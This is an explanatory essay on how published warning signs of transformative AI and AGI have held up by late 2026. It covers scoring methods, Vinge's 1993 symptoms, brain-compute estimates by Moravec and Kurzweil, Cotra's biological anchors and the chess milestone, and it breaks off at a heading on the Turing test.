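# How past warning signs of transformative AI held up

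## What counts as a warning sign and how to score one

A warning sign of transformative AI is an event or measurement that someone named in advance as evidence that artificial intelligence was, or was not, about to change the world on a very large scale. Economists, forecasters, AI researchers and AI companies have published such signs since the 1990s. Some are single events, such as a machine passing a conversation test. Others are measurements reaching a certain level, such as a rate of economic growth, an interest rate, or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test AI models). Both kinds are indicators, and the level at which an indicator counts as triggered is its threshold. Many indicators have had years or decades to appear, so we can compare what people expected with what had happened by December 2026.

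### Transformative AI and AGI

"Transformative AI" is a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more checkable one, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could carry out every function of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or earned more than half of all wages. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition. A system might meet the science or jobs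 condition years before the rough definition, because those two conditions concern what AI can do and the rough definition concerns its effect on the world.

Readers tend to think "transformative AI" means a smaller change than it does. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much milder change. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. Those measures changed far more after the original industrial revolution than they did in response to the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

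Most published signs refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the less demanding concept. A system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world without being AGI.

Whether an AI system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, using tests adapted from human psychology. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests one claim against five families of definition: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated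 adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and under the economic family the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser found researchers on both sides of the question. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, a view he published in 2023. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the AGI field, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power than today's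 models. By late November, after a run of AI-assisted proofs in mathematics, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) expressed both views in one sentence, saying that people still set the research agenda, "yet the threshold has clearly been crossed".

### Why people want signs, and what water has to do with it

Looking for warning signs is useful mainly because it gives people more time to act. Policymakers can seldom foresee what a technology will do before its release, and afterwards it may be too late to shape it. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) argued that some harms from AI may be too great to govern after the fact, and that early warnings would also give the public time to debate what it wants. They also argued that expert surveys yield dates but cannot show why experts disagree or what would change their minds.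 Their own method asks experts to map which milestones depend on which others, and then to watch the ones that many others depend on. In 22 of the interview transcripts for the more recent *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers discussed milestones that would considerably change their views. Coding ability came up most often, and one participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of generated code, all of them correct.

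In a later essay, *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky doubted that transformative AI would feel close until it was very close. He compared forecasting it to watching a pan of water that has warmed from 70°F to 150°F without bubbling. Someone who looks only for bubbles will report that nothing is happening, but someone who has a thermometer and knows that water boils at 212°F can tell that bubbles are on the way. His real-world example was January 2020, when COVID-19 had filled few hospitals and closed few schools but case counts were already growing exponentially.

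Some published warning signs are trends in a measurable quantity, such as the computing power that developers put into a model. Others are visible events, such as a machine winning a famous contest. A trend can give long notice only to someone who has correctly guessed the level that matters, and nobody knows that level for AI. A visible event requires no such guess, but it may come when the transformation is already under way.

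Karnofsky also warned against relying on the trend in how impressive AI seems overall. AI has not progressed steadily from passing a fourth-grade science exam to passing a fifth-grade one, and so on up to Nobel-worthy work. Programs could beat any human at chess by 1997, but telling pictures of dogs from pictures of cats was still the subject of a programming contest in 2013. He also found that AI researchers disagreed about whether the same new result was huge or minor.

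### Four claims in one sentence

Chess also shows how much a short prediction can contain. Imagine an author who wrote in 1970 that when a computer beats the world chess champion, AGI will be close. The sentence makes or implies four claims:

1. A computer will beat the champion.
2. It will do so before AGI exists.
3. AGI will follow soon afterwards.
4. Whoever sees the match will then have time to act.

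The author would have been right about the match and that it came before AGI. The claim that AGI would follow soon was wrong on any ordinary reading of "soon", so we can't properly judge whether the sign left time to act. It would be unfair to give the author full marks because of the match, or none because of the AGI claim. The claims can also fail in other combinations. For example, a sign might appear only after AGI, or appear just before it and leave only a week to act.

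A false alarm is an indicator that triggers but isn't followed by the predicted event within the stated time. A miss is an indicator that hasn't triggered even though the development is under way. Lead time is the interval between the trigger and the event. Economists call an indicator leading if it moves before the thing it tracks, and lagging if it moves only afterward.

### How far a sign should move the odds

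Whether a sign is good evidence depends on how probable it is if transformative AI is near, compared with how probable it is if transformative AI is not near. Authors rarely make this comparison explicit. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A sign with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, however dramatic it looks.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI is near, and consider two invented signs. The common sign has a 90% chance of appearing if transformative AI is near and a 60% chance if it is not. The rare sign has a 60% chance of appearing if transformative AI is near and a 10% chance if it is not. In 100 such situations, we would expect transformative AI to be near in 20. The common sign would appear in 18 of those 20 and in 48 of the other 80, so transformative AI would be near in 18 of its 66 appearances, or 27%. The rare sign would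 appear in 12 of the 20 and in 8 of the other 80, so transformative AI would be near in 12 of its 20 appearances, or 60%.

| | Chance of appearing if near | Chance of appearing if not near | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes, if it appears | 20% becomes, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sign | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Rare sign | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% | 10% |

Multiplying odds gives the same results. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives 0.375, a 27% chance, and multiplying it by 6 gives 1.5, a 60% chance.

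People tend to forget the last column of the table. The common sign is absent in 2 of the 20 near cases and 32 of the 80 others, so its absence lowers the chance to 2 in 34, about 6%. The rare sign is absent in 8 and 72 cases, so its absence lowers the chance only to 8 in 80, or 10%. The common sign is therefore a poor alarm, but its absence is more reassuring than the rare sign's. Chess was probably a sign of this sort. It is hard to imagine an AGI that could not learn to play chess well, so as long as no machine could, there was some reason to think AGI was distant. Once a machine could, that was only weak evidence that AGI was near.

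The common sign also produces more false alarms but fewer misses (48 and 2) than the rare sign (8 of each). Which sign is preferable depends on how much harm a false alarm does, so a government that must close laboratories in response to a sign will choose differently from one that only has to commission a study. The likelihood ratio also leaves out timing, so a lagging indicator can have an excellent ratio and still give no advance notice.

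If an author gave probabilities for dated events, we can also calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. For example, suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the first happens. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, which average about 0.14. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Someone who declared the first two certain and the third impossible would score 0.33 despite getting two out of three right, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

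### Two earlier audits

The best-known check of old AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year and calculated how many years ahead the forecaster was predicting. The most common answer was 16 to 25 years, given by 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern. If people say "about twenty years" in every decade, their saying it is almost no evidence that AI is near, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The data did not support a popular joke that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

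The study's other conclusion, that experts did no better than anyone else, is often cited but rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts reported the error in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The public dataset has no column that separates experts from non-experts; Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at the prediction. The error does not affect the clustering, since the two groups together still put 34 of 95 predictions in the 16-to-25-year range. However, the clustering also depends on which predictions are listed, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cuts the list to 65 after corrections. The median predicted year remained 2030 and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046, but AI Impacts did not rerun the original analysis.

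Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for poor forecasts still holds despite the error. Experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI decades ahead has to wait decades to find out. They added that people can estimate fairly well how long hard work will take, but not when an insight will come. Their example of such an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians found with an AI's help in November 2026.

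Since 2018, each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended with a handful of predictions for the next twelve months. The writers grade these in the following edition without altering the wording. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point, a difference of nine points that depends only on the scoring rule. The writers are grading their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. Most of the predictions concern unusual events, so a coin toss is not the right comparison.

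Most of the misses were errors of timing, and that pattern is more useful than the total. In 2018 the report's writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Getting the date wrong is forgivable in general commentary on technology but serious in a warning sign, because a warning is useful mainly for telling people when something will happen.

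### The scoring sheet

Each of the ten sets of signs below gets the same five entries.

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Wording and date | What the author published and when, including any threshold, deadline and definition of AGI |
| Appearance | Whether the sign appeared, and in what year |
| Inference | What the author said the sign would mean |
| Aftermath | What followed, and how much notice the sign gave |
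| Verdict | Informative, misleading or undecided |

A sign is informative if its appearance or continued absence pointed towards what then happened, and would have been less likely had things turned out differently. It is misleading if it appeared but the expected development did not follow, or if the development happened without it. All other signs are undecided, including any whose deadline has not passed.

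Much of the score sheet can be filled in without agreement on whether transformative AI has arrived. We can check whether a machine passed a given test by a given year, or whether a predicted consequence, such as mass unemployment, occurred. We can also check deadlines. If a sign appeared in 1997 and its author promised AGI within ten years, it was a false alarm even for those who hold that AGI came with the first large language models. If the author defined AGI, we use that definition. Otherwise, we score the sign "undecided" only if the verdict would change from one reasonable definition to another.

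Hindsight is harder to guard against. Someone who knows how things turned out will read a vague sentence as a precise one, and will think a sign was bound to appear or bound to mean nothing. Armstrong and Sotala recommended extracting the most reasonable testable version of a prediction, and warned against strengthening claims we dislike or weakening claims we favour. Recording the author's inference separately from what happened later helps a little. But history ran only once, so the chance that a real sign would have appeared anyway is always somebody's estimate, unlike the stipulated percentages for the common sign and the rare sign.

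The predictions available for scoring are a biased sample. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives reasons why people are more likely to announce early dates for human-level AI than late ones, and estimates that this shifts the median by less than a decade. Optimists are also more likely to enter the field, as AI Impacts (2015) pointed out, so expert opinion may lean towards early dates in surveys as well as in voluntary statements. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five famous cases, and predictions usually become famous by coming strikingly true, failing badly or starting a quarrel. The State of AI Report avoids this bias by grading every prediction it printed. The ten sets of signs here are well known, so the share of them that proves informative should not be taken as an estimate of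 how well an ordinary published sign performs.

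## Vernor Vinge's symptoms of 1993 and computers as powerful as a brain

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology was about to create minds greater than human. These minds would design still better ones, faster and faster, and nobody could predict what would happen after that, so he called the event the Singularity. In the essay version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he repeated the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

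Superhuman intelligence is a harder standard than AGI or transformative AI. It also need not be AI. Vinge thought it might come from computer networks, from people working very closely with computers, or from biological improvements to the brain. Whatever the route, he expected symptoms on the way:

- Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite.
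- True technological unemployment, which people had often predicted, would finally arrive.
- Ideas would spread ever faster, and even radical ones would soon be commonplace.
- The triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it.

Vinge also named a sign that would count against his forecast. If brains compute far more than most people suppose, or if machines cannot think at all, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work that further progress required.

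Vinge did not think advance notice would let anyone stop the Singularity. He argued that governments would carry on even if they understood and feared the danger, because each advance in automation gives such a large advantage over rivals. He thought people could, at best, influence how it began.

Fifteen years later Vinge wrote "Signs of the Singularity" for an *IEEE Spectrum* special report, *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008). He kept 2030 as his latest date, barring catastrophe, and added a fifth route, through the tiny processors embedded in everyday objects. He also borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's image of the tasks that only humans can do as dry land and machines as the sea. The land was once a continent but had become an archipelago by the end of the twentieth century. By this measure, the sign to watch is whether any tasks remain that only humans can do.

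Vinge was less optimistic about visible signs in his 2008 essay than in his 1993 one. He thought that if humanity and its networks together became a superhuman being, people could go on arguing about whether anything had happened, but that if AI researchers created one first, there might be no time to argue. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes him imagining an experiment that finally works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours".

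By 2010 friends were asking Vinge whether events were on schedule. In his notes for a conference talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he answered that they were, and kept the same dates. He cited the growth of supercomputers, which was as expected, and the way computer models had taken over the sciences, but he did not mention unemployment.

### Jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and divided them into fifths. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed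 fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%, which is slower growth but not technological unemployment.

By contrast, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so exposed jobs employed 19% fewer young people than if they had grown at the same rate as the others. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

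The declines in employment also vary with how people use AI. Using Anthropic's data on requests to its model Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work alongside it. The declines were concentrated in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This is close to what Vinge described, since employment fell for beginners but not for experts.

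It is much less certain that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Some critics blamed high interest rates instead. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists replied that rates affect employment generally but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Their August revision adds a better argument, that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

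Other researchers have looked for a general decline in exposed occupations and not found one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three such studies from 2025, by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues, and their own first result is consistent with these. Comparisons between firms that adopt AI and firms that do not are hard to interpret, because firms choose whether to adopt, and those that do may have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

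The automation of higher-level work has begun, but technological unemployment had not appeared by June 2026. I think its absence is no more than mildly reassuring. Employers need time to reorganise around a new technology, and a laboratory could build a superhuman system before many of them had done so, in which case unemployment would be a lagging indicator. The shortfall among young workers is weak evidence in the other direction, because a useful but ordinary office technology could also produce it.

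### Ideas, surprises and the curve that kept rising

Vinge gave no way to measure how fast ideas spread, but his own idea is a fair example of a radical one becoming commonplace. In the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* report, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore called himself a sceptic, and the psychologist Steven Pinker saw not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. By 2026 the head of Nvidia was announcing that AGI had arrived. But the internet would have sped up the spread of ideas whether or not superhuman intelligence was coming, so the likelihood ratio of this symptom must be close to 1.

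The surprising trigger has not occurred. AI has improved fairly predictably since 2020, as Scott Alexander argued in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The relation between computing power and performance has mostly held, with one notable bend around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. Even if Vinge proves right about the surprise, it cannot serve as a warning, because it is the event it would warn of.

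The levelling-off of hardware is the easiest of Vinge's signs to check. In the early 2000s several supercomputers could already perform more than 10 trillion operations a second, and by 2010 Vinge was writing of "petaflops computing", meaning a thousand trillion. The speed of single processors did flatten. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong's audit of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, pointed out that it had diverged from the total power of supercomputers, which gain by running many processors at once. AI turned out to need this parallel computing power, which kept improving. Vinge had allowed for a mixed result in his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, where he thought some kinds of hardware would probably keep improving while others stalled.

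| Vinge's sign | Appeared by December 2026? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of higher-level jobs | Partly, mainly at entry level since 2022 | Undecided |
| True technological unemployment | No | Undecided until 2030 |
| Ideas spreading ever faster | Probably, but Vinge gave no measure | Undecided, and weak either way |
| A trigger that surprises its makers | No | Undecided, with no lead time if it comes |
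| Hardware levelling off in the early 2000s | No, except for single processors | Informative by its absence |

Continued growth in hardware removed one reason to think superhuman AI was impossible, and the AI of the 2020s depended on that growth. But the growth was very little help in predicting when superhuman AI would arrive.

### From the retina to the brain

Vinge's dates depended on when computers would become as powerful as a human brain. He thought it "probably foolish" to expect a machine equal to a human before then. He allowed that a weaker computer might run a human-level mind very slowly, but judged it more likely that developing the software would take many false starts, and so it would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

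Nobody knew how much computing power would match a human brain. Vinge reported that at a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority thought a single neuron might do so much computation that computers were short by a factor of ten billion.

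Moravec set out his method in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job.

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
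2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about 1 billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 100 trillion instructions a second, or 10¹⁴ (a 1 followed by 14 zeros).

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general computer running at 3 trillion instructions a second, one thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This seems a weak check, because a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

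The third step is the shakiest, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of any brain tissue does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec could have scaled by the number of neurons instead. His paper gives the retina 100 million and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would put the brain at 10¹² instructions a second instead of 10¹⁴. His estimate also assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It works out to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which is probably too few to simulate the cell.

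Moravec acknowledged that his own figure had changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recalled getting about 10¹² in the early 1970s by counting switching operations, 10¹³ in the 1980s by scaling up the retina by neuron count, and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s by scaling it up by volume. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the machine in about ten years, but by the late 1970s he was hoping for a supercomputer in about twenty years. He then gave up on governments paying for one and waited for cheap computers.

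Moravec's forecast depends on price because he did not expect anyone to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected to happen in the 2020s at the pace of the late 1990s. Even then he did not expect immediate equality, and the subheading of his article *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which machines of this power would start to rival human intelligence.

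### Kurzweil's crossing date

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second, two hundred times Moravec's figure. He predicted that an ordinary computer would match it by 2019. A blog post, *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), put the predicted computer's price at about $6,000 in 2019 dollars and compared the prediction with an 18-core iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000. The iMac performed about 11 trillion floating-point operations (FLOPs, or single pieces of arithmetic) a second. Kurzweil's figure is about 1,800 times higher.

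The same computer was short of Moravec's estimate by a factor of nine, but it had already reached the figure of 10¹³ that he had used in the 1980s.

| Estimate | Brain, operations per second | Hardware date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | About ten years, with an Apollo-sized effort | No such effort. Deep Blue's chess chips passed the level in 1997 |
| Moravec, 1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 | A desktop costing somewhat more got there by 2019 |
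| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s | Supercomputers passed it in the 2000s. The 2019 desktop was nine times short |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | A $6,000 computer by 2019 | The 2019 desktop was about 1,800 times short |

The units do not match exactly, since an instruction is not the same as a floating-point operation, but that hardly matters next to a factor of 1,800. The supercomputer entry comes from the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, which put IBM's $30 million Blue Gene above 10¹⁴ while its successor, Roadrunner, was still being planned.

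Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for Armstrong to assess them in bulk. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong asked nine volunteers to rate 172 predictions about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil had rated 102 of 108 of his own predictions correct. Armstrong still thought him an acceptable forecaster, because specific predictions about a date ten years away would mostly be wrong if made at random.

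The predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned 3,078 judgements. About 24% of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true" and 65% were "false" or "weakly false", with "false" alone making up half of the total. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told volunteers to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which soon made remote classes and meetings normal for a while. He also told them to ignore how trivial or specific a prediction was, so easy predictions counted as much as hard ones.

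These totals are only indirect evidence about the brain-power forecast, because they cover everything from encryption to virtual reality. All five predictions that every assessor rejected concerned lifelike images or simulated touch. A comment beneath the first audit is more relevant. Its writer, who had graded Kurzweil's earlier predictions and looked over those for 2019, thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation. If so, useful AI software arrived before the cheap computer, as powerful as a brain, that was meant to make it possible.

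### Running a model and training one

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how much computing it takes to run a mind. A modern AI model also has to learn, which takes vastly more computing than any one moment of use. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and each is used in roughly two operations for every word or word-fragment the model handles. At the speed of human speech, about 2.5 words a second, running GPT-3 takes around 10¹² operations a second, a hundredth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Training it took about 10²³ operations. A computer matching Moravec's figure would have needed 10⁹ seconds for that, or about 32 years.

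Moravec partly anticipated this. His 1998 paper predicts that large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as one that would fit in a robot, would do the learning and pass the results to cheap copies. But he still based his threshold on the power of the copy rather than the factory computer.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, moved the threshold to training in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). In the summary that Holden Karnofsky wrote, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the question is what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second. She allowed a transformative model ten times as much, 10¹⁶, because engineers would probably design less efficiently than evolution. For most of her scenarios she then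 multiplied three quantities:

*training computation = operations per second × seconds per learning episode × number of episodes*

The number of episodes grows with the number of parameters, which Cotra put at around 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The length of an episode is how long the model must act before its performance can be scored. This is different from the time horizon researchers now use to describe a model's abilities. An episode lasts about a second when the task is predicting the next word, but might take years of simulated experience when the task is managing a long project. Cotra called this length her biggest source of uncertainty, and changing it alone moved her middle estimate from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸.

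Three of her six anchors are versions of that calculation with short, medium and long episodes. In a fourth, the genome anchor, she keeps the long episodes but assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million. With five-year episodes and one episode per parameter, the result is roughly 10³³.

The other two anchors don't use the formula. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ operations a second by a billion seconds, the first 32 years of a person's life, to get 10²⁴. She then raised it a thousandfold, partly because existing models already needed far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied about 10²⁵ operations a second, the combined computation of all animals alive at any moment, by the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, to get 10⁴¹.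 Tiny creatures such as nematode worms account for nearly all of that computation.

The table gives her weight for each anchor. The two right-hand columns are a simple projection from GPT-3's 10²³ in 2020, explained below.

| Anchor | Training computation with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Reached at 3.6× a year | Reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% | 2027 | 2024 |
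| Short episodes | 10³¹ | 20% | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | about 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium episodes | between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% | 2034–2047 | 2028–2035 |
| Long episodes | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |
| More than any of these | – | 10% | – | – |

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, had taken about 10²³ operations to train, at a cost of around $1 million. Cotra also reasoned that if so little computing could produce a transformative model, some company would already have built one. She therefore ruled out anything below that level and lowered the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor before she set its weight.

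Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. Alexander traces most of the error to one input. Cotra expected developers' effective computing, meaning raw computing multiplied by improvements in method, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that John Crox used in a 2025 report card on a later version of the model. Raw computing grew faster than she expected, but the larger error was in methods. Better methods made each operation about three times as productive every year, and she had assumed about 1.3 times. Her assumption relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. With the corrected numbers, the later version gives AGI in 2030.

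The projections in the table assume that growth never slows, which is unrealistic for spending, so they are not forecasts. They do show how much one growth rate matters. If the raw computing used in training grew by a factor of 3.6 a year from 10²³ operations in 2020, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁶ in 2026, well past the computing a human brain does in 32 years (the lifetime anchor). Including better methods raises this to the equivalent of about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods, which is still short of the other anchors.

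### How much notice hardware gave

In his 2008 essay, Vinge recalls that Moravec had projected in 1988 that hardware for roughly human-level performance would exist by 2010. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later used this projection to argue against forecasting AI from hardware trends. As the online digest *Hans Moravec* relates his argument, Moravec predicted the growth in processing power almost exactly and expected human-level AI in 2010. On that reading, hardware parity with the brain was a false alarm, because supercomputers reached it on time but nothing resembling human-level AI followed for at least a decade.

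Vinge's own claim was weaker, that human-level machines would not come *before* brain-level hardware, and it has held up. Until about 2005 it gave people a decent reason to doubt that such machines were close, but it has been of little use since. A training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations that takes three months needs computers that perform more than 10¹⁹ operations a second, a thousand times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Hardware has now passed the brain's level on every estimate in common use. Only people who think neurons do vastly more than these estimates assume can still disagree. The neurobiologist Steven Rose took that view in 2008, arguing that the brain also computes through genetic, hormonal and other processes.

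Estimates of how powerful a computer must be to match a brain differ too widely for any government to plan around this warning sign, because each factor of ten shifts the date by years. If computers double in power every year, as Moravec thought they were doing in the late 1990s, they would take between seven and eight years to cover the factor of 200 between his figure and Kurzweil's. If they double every two years, they would take about fifteen. The factor of ten billion that worried some participants in the 1992 workshop would take 33 years at the faster rate and 66 at the slower.

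Estimates of the computing needed for training also differ by a factor of ten billion, between the short-episode anchor and the evolution anchor. The two would be reached 18 years apart at the growth rate Cotra expected, and about ten years apart at the rate that occurred. Faster progress means that an error in the threshold shifts the forecast by fewer years, though it also leaves less time to discover the error. Alexander thinks the anchors hardly mattered for this reason, and points out that dropping all of them except a brain-sized model with episodes of hours to days would barely change the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the computing AGI needs is the hard part, and that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised the model, improved it mainly by replacing the anchors with his own estimates.

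The objection seems right about warning signs, whatever one thinks of the forecast. Averaging over anchors can produce a sensible date, but it doesn't identify the level of computing at which people should act. The biological comparisons also didn't reflect developments in AI. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, noticed that Cotra had judged how far engineering lags behind nature partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

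## The Turing test and the checklists built on it

Some warning signs were feats that were thought to require a thinking being, and for decades the best known was winning at chess. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. In 1965 Simon added that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both forecasts as failures. Their deadlines were 1968 for the chess champion and 1985 for machines that could do any job, a gap of seventeen years.

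Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years late. Seventeen years after that, in 2014, no machine could do anything close to all human work. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess had been a proxy for thinking in general, and it suddenly mattered less once a machine had won. Much of Deep Blue's strength came from chips that could only play chess. The software that first beat estimated human performance at classifying objects in pictures, in 2015, used neural networks, which learn from examples and owed little to Deep Blue. The match was a false alarm for anyone who took it to mean that general intelligence was close.

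### Why conversation seemed a better test

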